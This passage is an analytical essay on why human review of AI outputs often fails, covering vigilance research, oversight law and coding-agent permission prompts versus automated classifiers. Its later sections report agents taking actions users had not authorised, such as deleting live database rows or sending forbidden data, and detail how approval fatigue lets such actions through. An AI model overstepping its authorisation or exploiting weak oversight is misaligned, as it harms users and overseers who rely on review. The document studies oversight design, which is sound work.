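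Targets also give reviewers a reason to ration their attention. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several duties shift their effort to the ones their employer measures. If an office counts the claims clerks close per hour but not the errors they catch, the most careful clerk will appear to be the slowest.

### What the reviewing job is like

Generative AI has also shifted work from writers to reviewers. Tate and Yang report on a discussion with people from industry in New Zealand in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*. The person who wrote a report used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and AI has roughly reversed those shares. Someone with little expertise can produce a plausible 50-page report in under half an hour, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. Reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up. These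 are impressions from one panel, but programmers who must approve a coding agent's actions one by one describe a similar fatigue.

In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, twelve people with marking experience had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by re-marking every answer themselves but soon found this unworkable. Some said they felt bored, frustrated or useless, and one group worried about being responsible for mistakes they had no time to find.

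After trying the task, the participants independently proposed the second view's remedy of checking only some of the answers, such as those with full marks or none, or those where the AI was least confident. Two groups designed screens without accept and reject buttons for individual answers, so that nobody would feel obliged to mark every test. One participant, who concentrated on students the AI might wrongly fail, found the work more satisfying than the rest of the group did.

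The researchers connect these reactions to the SMART model of work design, in which good jobs are stimulating, let people develop mastery and autonomy, connect them with others, and make tolerable demands. Approving a queue of nearly perfect drafts offers little of this. The researchers did not measure whether better-designed work raises the catch rate, and one short session with 12 people couldn't have settled it. But the workshops show that conscientious people with relevant expertise can fail at a review task because of how someone else set it up.

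### Misses that effort does not prevent

Even a reviewer who wants to check everything will miss more errors as a shift goes on. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals on long watches. He asked people to watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about one jump in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. People who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests did not show the same decline, so managers may be able to fix the problem by scheduling breaks, but not by asking reviewers to try harder.

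Unlike the signals in Mackworth's task, a claim stays on the screen, so a tired clerk can read it again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast for medical images, which stay on the screen until the reader moves on, while the signals in vigilance experiments vanish.

Rare errors are also harder to catch at any time of day. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Experts show this low-prevalence effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists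 missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read just those 100 cases in a single session, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but they were no worse at telling targets from non-targets. The increase in the evidence they needed was large, though probably overstated, since smaller studies found bigger increases. It was about the same in professionals as in novices.

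Some of that shift is good reasoning. Suppose an odd phrase is ten times as common in wrong drafts as in right ones. If half of all drafts are wrong, a draft with the phrase is 91% likely to be wrong. That probability falls to 17% if only 2% of drafts are wrong, and a sensible clerk would want more evidence before rejecting the draft. How much more depends on the harm a miss would do, and missing a cancer does far more harm than ordering an unnecessary second scan.

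Wandering attention may explain much of the rest. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering could explain most of the extra misses of rare targets, although the researchers think rarity also has some direct effect. Participants got no feedback on accuracy, and Caruso and colleagues found that people shift their standards less without it. Mind wandering may therefore explain a smaller share of misses when people do get feedback.

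The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt by Wolfe and colleagues that included making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms. Motivation makes some difference, as *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found a smaller effect when people earned a reward for the rare target.

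Comparing a date with a policy is a more explicit procedure than spotting a shape, so claims clerks may do better than these searchers. If they don't, the checking rule becomes even less favourable, because as errors become rarer, reviewers also become less likely to catch each one, and both changes reduce the value of a check.

### When deference is the better policy

Reviewers have reasons besides saving effort to accept an AI's conclusion. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that people are often right to believe experts even when they can't assess the experts' reasons. He gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment alone. Anyone who refused to rely on others in such a case would have less well-founded beliefs.

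Joseph Raz made a stronger claim about practical authority. He argued that if you would act better by following someone's directives than by weighing the reasons yourself, the directives should replace your own weighing rather than count as one more reason in it. Raz called this pre-emption, and Linda Zagzebski later applied it to belief. On her account, a person who adjusts a more reliable source's conclusion to fit their own opinion loses some of the reliability that made the source worth consulting.

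The experts' results in the teaching-video study described earlier show how this could happen. If 200 of 10,000 drafts were wrong, a claims clerk with the same catch and false-alarm rates would miss 112 of the errors and reject about 980 correct drafts. If each rejection reversed the AI's decision, the office would send out about 1,092 wrong decisions, compared with 200 if the clerk had accepted every draft.

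Breast screening provides a real example of the risk. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acting as second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Whether they should generally have deferred to the AI also depends on how many of its mistakes they corrected.

Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has set aside all their own reasons can't recognise when an authority has gone badly wrong. Raz left open a possible exception for clear mistakes, which a person can see without redoing the work. For example, a clerk could accept the AI's reading of an exclusion clause and still stop a payment larger than the customer claimed. This division of labour would be sensible, but the clerk would be reviewing only for clear mistakes.

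For every other kind of error, a clerk who defers is rubber-stamping, even with good reasons to defer. The decisions may be as good as anyone in the office could make. But if 2% of drafts are wrong, 2% of decisions will be wrong too. A clerk who caught 70% of the errors would bring that down to 0.6%. The insurer may be right to trust the AI, but it has only one assessment of the claim, so it can't count the clerk's approval as further evidence that the AI is correct.

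### Rationing without knowing it

Supporters of the first view can accept this arithmetic and still object that rationing is sensible only if reviewers know they are doing it. A clerk who decides to spend one minute on small storm claims and six on large ones can explain that policy and change it when the AI starts making new mistakes, but a clerk who hasn't noticed their checks shrinking from six minutes to one can't do either.

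Some of the second view's evidence is compatible with this reply. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe people as weighing costs and benefits subconsciously. Caruso and colleagues suggest that searchers may adjust to rare targets through implicit learning rather than deliberate strategy, though the evidence for that is thin. However, participants in Holstein and colleagues' experiment could explain how the bonus had changed their choices.

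Pay-offs can influence people's behaviour without their noticing, so better targets and lighter queues may help whether or not reviewers know they have cut back. Awareness matters most when conditions change. Suppose the error rate has been 0.5% for a year, and a software update raises it to 4%. Each check is now worth £14 to the insurer, more than three times its cost. A clerk who had knowingly cut back could start checking again as soon as the manager passed on the news, but one who believed they had been checking all along would see no reason to change.

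## Third view: approval structures assign responsibility, not judgment

Suppose a customer complains, and the insurer discovers that the software update has raised the error rate to 4%. Within minutes the manager can look up which clerk approved the claim and when. The manager is on record as the system's owner, so the customer's lawyer knows whom to write to. Nobody can tell whether the clerk thought about the claim, because the log doesn't record that. On the third view, the structure has worked, because the insurer built it to make someone answerable for every decision and never used it to measure whether the decisions were good.

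An auditor would check that every payment has an approver, that the approver had the right permissions, and that the panel of senior adjusters met when it should have. These are easy to confirm. The catch rate is harder to measure, and the insurer may not welcome the result, since an insurer that knows its clerks stop only four errors in ten has to do something about it. Until the insurer measures the catch rate, better training or a shorter queue might raise it without anybody knowing.

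### Structure as ceremony

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their offices and procedures because regulators, funders and customers expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Having them brings legitimacy, which in turn brings money and protection from blame. But the expected structure often fits the daily work badly. Organisations cope by keeping the structure on paper while staff do the work as best they can, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers avoid inspecting the work closely, because inspection would reveal how far it differs from the official structure. Instead, everyone assumes that colleagues are competent and acting in good faith.

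A claims office has a reason to decouple approval from judgment. Customers and regulators expect a person to decide, but having a person judge every claim would use up most of the time the AI saves. If the clerk's approval stays in the process and nobody asks what it involves, the insurer can satisfy the regulator and clear the queue. This can happen without anyone lying or even planning it.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a similar pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997), after auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals and universities. Auditors can't redo all the work they audit, so they mostly examine the organisation's system for checking itself. Organisations respond by producing records that an auditor can examine. Power called audits "rituals of verification" because they reassure the people who rely on them, even though it is unclear what they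 show about the work. When an audited organisation fails, people usually demand more auditing. In the claims office, an auditor who sampled 500 approvals and found a name and a time on each would report that the control was operating. The auditor would report the same for Reviewer A, who caught 90% of the errors, and Reviewer B, who caught about 2%.

Power also thought auditing could change the work itself, because staff would put their effort where the auditor would look. For example, a clerk who writes a careful paragraph under every approval has less time to read receipts.

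An approval can also stay on file after a tool's role has changed. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes how this happens when a tool introduced to support decisions ends up making them, or one for summarising documents starts ranking them. She recommends treating a material model update as an event that may reopen the approval, which would have helped the insurer in the example. She still sees value in the controls and thinks firms without them are worse placed to notice such changes. Meyer and Rowan's theory and Power's explain how a review step could survive for years without any reviewing, but they don't show how many review steps are like that.

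### Who absorbs the blame

If a structure exists to assign responsibility, it matters who ends up responsible. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that responsibility often falls on the nearest person, even one who had little control over what happened. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

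One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

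The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, began when the tubes that measure airspeed iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Airbus knew about the icing and had begun replacing the part on other aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish points out that US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software flies it for most of the journey. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

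Her third case is closest to a reviewer's job. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road, while a safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features were off because Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

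Elish picked famous accidents to illustrate an idea, and she writes about public perceptions of blame in America, not legal liability. In her counterexample, the press blamed the computer after a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the story broke, investigators had spent months on it and traced the fault to the manufacturer.

Claims offices have the mismatch between control and responsibility that Elish describes. The decision carries the clerk's name but not the names of the people who chose the AI system and decided that one clerk could handle 120 drafts a day. A clerk who misses a lapsed policy has made a mistake, as the operators and the safety driver did, but disciplining the clerk would not change the workload of 120 drafts a day.

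### Adding a person to fix a machine

Well-meaning policymakers can also create such a structure by falling into what *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls the MABA-MABA trap. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which go back to a 1951 report on air traffic control by the psychologist Paul Fitts. A policymaker who worries that an algorithm will fail in unusual cases, and knows that people are flexible, adds a person to the process.

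A person and a machine working together form a system with its own weaknesses, so their strengths don't necessarily add up. The person may defer to the machine, lose the skills needed to correct it, or slow it down without improving it. In the claims office, the insurer adds a clerk because people handle odd cases well, but the clerk's job is mostly to watch for rare errors, which people do badly.

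Lawmakers also seldom say what the person is there for. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles. The person might correct errors, step in when the system breaks down, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or take responsibility. The other roles are to slow the system down, preserve a human job, connect the system with its users, and be a "stand-in", meaning proof that somebody has done something about the risk. They suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins, though they don't try to count them. A review step can preserve a job without catching any errors, because that role requires only an employee, while correcting errors requires engaged review.

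Their example comes from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. Without human involvement, MIDAS sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check, charged those who failed to reply, and began taking their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed. Human review may have removed many errors, although the reviewed cases may also have differed from the others. When the state settled a class action, it promised to involve a person in every fraud determination, but it could keep that promise even if 44% of its findings were still wrong.

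### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that a person must keep discretion over the decision. Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely.

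The first of two flaws Green finds in human oversight policies is that people can't do what the policies require. A restriction on "solely" automated decisions is easy to avoid, because on a literal reading any nominal human involvement is enough. Giving people discretion doesn't reliably help either. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and detention rates rose. Policies that call for meaningful involvement usually require reviewers to be able to override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too heavily. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

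The second flaw is that the policies make bad systems acceptable. Officials can praise an algorithm as more accurate than people, then answer its critics by pointing to the person who checks it. Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, and defended it as a mere "second opinion". When Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match, the chief blamed the investigators, two of whom faced discipline, and said facial recognition hadn't failed. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green places more of the responsibility on the chief and the vendors, who had chosen to use the system.

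Green also discusses *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, if they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if a score can never change a sentence, it is pointless, and if it can, the court's worries about the score's errors still apply. The court did ask a counterfactual question, but it was about the score's influence rather than whether the judge would have noticed a wrong score. The court also relied on the judge's own account, which is an unreliable kind of evidence according to the first view.

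The first flaw is less general than Green makes it sound. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check at the time, whereas a clerk can look up whether a policy has lapsed. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The second flaw would exist without the first because, as he says, even reliable reviewers would draw attention away from the leaders who chose the system. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its human oversight works, and win public approval, before using the algorithm.

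### What the law requires in late 2026

A law can test a human step for presence, authority or effect. Presence means that a person took part. Authority means that the person had the power, competence and information to change the decision. Effect means that the person's involvement changes decisions that would otherwise be wrong.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Read literally, this tests only whether a person was involved, so a token reviewer could satisfy it. European regulators closed much of that gap in 2018 by saying that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Regulators also treat constant agreement with the machine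 as a warning sign. This comes closer to testing whether the review has any effect, but as Reviewer B shows, someone can disagree with the machine quite often and still catch almost no errors. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender takes the final step. A separate proposal to amend EU data-protection law was still before the European Parliament in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

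Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Under this wording, the clerk's presence alone is not enough. The Act also lets organisations automate more decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data, as long as they tell people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. An insurer therefore has less need of a token clerk, but it can still avoid those duties if the clerk's involvement counts as meaningful. The ICO had already said that a rubber stamp doesn't exempt a decision from the rules. The British test is mainly whether the reviewer has authority over the decision, and the record that the ICO's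 draft guidance asks for would be the evidence.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include AI that prices life and health insurance but not AI that settles claims for spoiled food. Developers must build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must also be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

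Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the awareness duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act concentrates on developers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A clerk could also pass a test on automation bias and still show it at work, since knowing that people over-rely on machines is different from noticing oneself doing it.

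These duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2026, but it amended the Act in July to delay them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as insurance pricing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the change, explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment also weakened a general duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now have to take measures to support their learning.

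| | Presence | Authority | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Enough on a literal reading | Required by regulators' guidance | Indirectly, through how often reviewers agree with the machine |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not enough | Part of "meaningful" involvement | No set measure |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Required | The main test | Oversight must be "effective", with no set measure |

An organisation could satisfy all three without knowing its catch rate.

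### A court looks behind the human step

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply because employees of a risk team in Kraków, Poland, had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court found that the employees' review had been little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and it hadn't given the drivers a chance to be heard. The court treated the decisions as automated, which entitled the drivers to information about the logic behind them.

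The court made Uber show that the human review was real, and the presence of people wasn't enough. It examined competence and procedure but didn't ask how many false fraud alerts the Kraków team had thrown out, so it tested the reviewers' authority and inferred their effect. As Power would predict, a company that wants to avoid the same result could keep employees' certificates on file and add a paragraph of reasons to each case. Hearing the driver is harder to reduce to paperwork, because a driver may have an explanation that isn't in the software's output.

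### What a named person is good for

Defenders of these structures can accept most of this criticism and still want a named person responsible for each decision. Someone whose claim the insurer wrongly refused needs a person who can reopen it and has to give an answer. The people MIDAS accused had only a machine that sent letters to mailboxes they didn't read. Even a person who had caught none of the errors could have helped them afterwards by answering the phone and returning their money. Elish agrees that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because society can't hold a machine accountable in ways that serve justice.

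A named owner can also stop the system, which is easier than reviewing every case well. If 30 customers complain in a week about the same misread clause, the manager can switch the AI off that afternoon without having caught any of the errors in advance. Without an owner, each department might reasonably wait for another to act. Being answerable may also make people check more carefully, though that is a question for experiments.

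This defence works better for a manager than for a clerk. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the decision. The manager can change the AI system, the queue and the staffing, while a clerk with three and a half minutes per draft can only change one claim at a time. Naming the clerk as the responsible person therefore doesn't give the customer anyone who can fix the cause of an error. Assigning responsibility also doesn't make an approval evidence that the claim was decided correctly. An insurer could keep its named owner so that customers can seek redress, but stop telling regulators that a person has checked every decision.

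### Organisations that wanted real review

The third view does not easily explain failures where people cared about the judgment itself and were not there to absorb blame or satisfy an auditor. The radiologists who missed 30% of the cancers slipped into their screening work were trying to find them, and their hospital wanted them to. Shaw and Nave's paid participants had good reason to want the right answer, but when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they still followed it more than half the time.

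OpenAI pays contractors to grade its models' answers and uses the grades to train the models, so it is paying for the contractors' judgment. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several of them lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. They presumably knew they weren't judging the answers themselves, which fits the second view better than the first.

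A supporter of the third view could reply that even a sincere organisation may reward the wrong things, for example by paying per answer graded. That is sometimes true, but it is an argument about incentives, which the second view already makes. Decoupling explains well why an office can keep a useless review step for years without finding out that it is useless, but it explains much less about why a radiologist looking for cancer misses it.

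## Fourth view: people should not approve each AI action

Even a radiologist looking for cancer can miss rare cases, so an organisation might do better to stop asking people to approve items one at a time. The fourth view is that people should decide what an AI system may do, judge its plans and step in when something goes wrong, while automated checks pass or block individual actions. In the claims office, the manager could cap payments at £500 and forbid payments on lapsed policies, and software would apply both rules to every draft. The clerks would decide how the AI should read an ambiguous exclusion clause instead of approving each claim the clause affects.

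Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that program by editing files and running commands. Many of them ask the user for permission before running a command. Each permission prompt is an approval workflow for a single action, and a user may face hundreds in one session.

### The case against approving single actions

When nearly every request is harmless, reading each one closely is rarely worth the effort, as the second view would predict. After enough prompts, people stop checking what they approve, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Some turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). People don't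 file reports when a prompt works, so these figures can't show how often prompts fail, but they do show that an approval step can annoy people into removing it.

Past approvals are also a poor guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that relaxes its limits after many approvals may therefore be responding to the user's fatigue.

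Even an alert reviewer may lack the information to judge a single action. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but the request doesn't show what the file contains. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. Those who also saw the exact command, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. When the screen organised the same facts around what the action would do, volunteers approved 24.2%, though this last improvement could be chance.

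This supports the fourth view's complaint about bare prompts, but it also shows that people make much better decisions with better information. However, the median decision took 33 seconds with the organised screen, twice as long as with the bare prompt. At that rate, a hundred requests would take nearly an hour. The test also differed from a normal working day, in which forbidden requests are rare and therefore easier to miss.

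Some large technology companies have also concluded that people should not approve each AI action. Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security argues that human approval is not the gold standard companies think it is, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that he prefers narrow permissions, automated guardrails and logs that record which agent acted for whom. This approach removes the approval step but keeps a named owner, because whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does. Hembree points out that Amazon sells agent services, which human approval slows down. However, Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon also added senior engineer reviews of AI-assisted changes after it lost orders in an incident involving an agent's bad advice.

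### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The most direct comparison of people with an automated check comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a program that allows or blocks actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip the classifier. A Claude model judges the rest from the user's messages and the agent's commands. It isn't shown the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to allow an action. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about those. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

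Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

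Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Presumably the danger in some commands was harder for both people and software to detect. An inattentive human is therefore a poor backup for an automated check, even though the two work differently.

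Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but part of the drop could also occur because people who click through everything may reach a fiftieth prompt sooner than people who read.

Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and it published these results to support making auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose company's database was at stake might read more carefully, although developers at work don't usually know that anyone is evaluating their choices. Every planted command was clearly dangerous, so the 89% is weak evidence about subtle ones. In a small set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, an earlier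 version of the check missed 17%. Some of those cases were in the set because an employee had refused the action, so people doing their ordinary work sometimes stop an agent.

A catch rate also means little without a false-rejection rate. The earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff. It caught 83% of the 52 real cases, so it performed roughly like Reviewer A, the good reviewer in the earlier example.

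Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions only, they depend on how many sessions the system flagged in each mode. For example, if each mode had 63 harmful sessions out of the same total, but the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% with no difference in harm. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work.

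In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't make people safe. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which protects the user even if nobody notices a bad command.

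Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers depend on). This advice is consistent with the experiment if a person who reads three important requests a day behaves differently from one who has just clicked through fifty, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Why people reject plans but not prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. A plan lists what the agent intends to do, and the user can edit, accept or refuse it before work starts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* argues that users most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy.

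The 97% approval rate, like any approval rate, proves little by itself. The experiment is the reason to think that many users aren't reading what they approve. The contrast shows that these users haven't simply given up on supervising the agent, since they push back when it asks them something they have an opinion about.

A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents fits this reading (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). The most common reasons they gave for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Users know what they wanted better than any classifier does, and most of the misses Anthropic examined in its check involved a wrong guess about what the user had authorised.

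Plans may also get more attention because they explain more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that the most common prompts in current products often show just a one-line raw command, while plans and file edits come with much richer information. If this explains the contrast, more informative prompts might narrow it.

The 39% rejection rate doesn't show what share of bad plans users catch, because a user may refuse a sound plan after changing their mind or because they prefer another design. Measuring the catch rate would require planting flawed plans, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. A sound plan can also still end in a forbidden action. In the invoice example, "Send the auditor a summary" would have passed any review.

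People who stop approving each action may still watch the agent in other ways. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving to monitoring, and that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. It acknowledges that these users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Software is also unusually easy to test, as Anthropic notes, whereas a claims office can't run a payment decision to see whether it works.

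In the survey, developers who granted agents more autonomy didn't use more safeguards to compensate, and they tended to approve actions without close review more often. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some kind of action without looking closely, only slightly fewer than the 67% of other developers. Careful code review doesn't make up for this, because an agent that reads a password file may leave no trace in the code. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to often approve some kind of action without looking closely (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers didn't try to recruit a representative sample.

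### Does adding a person improve accuracy?

A human reviewer can make good decisions worse. If each rejection reverses the AI's decision, a reviewer improves accuracy only by rejecting more wrong drafts than good ones. In the earlier notation, with *e* for the error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-rejection rate, that means

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

At a 2% error rate, the reviewer does more good than harm only if they are more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong draft as a good one. Reviewer A, who catches 90% of wrong drafts and rejects 0.5% of good ones, is 180 times as likely. If the AI improves until only 0.5% of its drafts are wrong, the threshold rises to 199, and Reviewer A does slightly more harm than good. Out of 10,000 drafts, A would stop 45 of the 50 wrong ones and reject about 50 good ones.

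Offices can reduce this problem by treating a rejection as a request for a second look. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Blocking a harmless command makes a coding agent retry once, while allowing a bad one might destroy a company's database. A reviewer can therefore still be worth having even if they lower accuracy.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In these experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary.

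When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. The AI also scored 73% on bird photographs, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review becomes less useful as AI improves, because fewer reviewers are better than the system they review.

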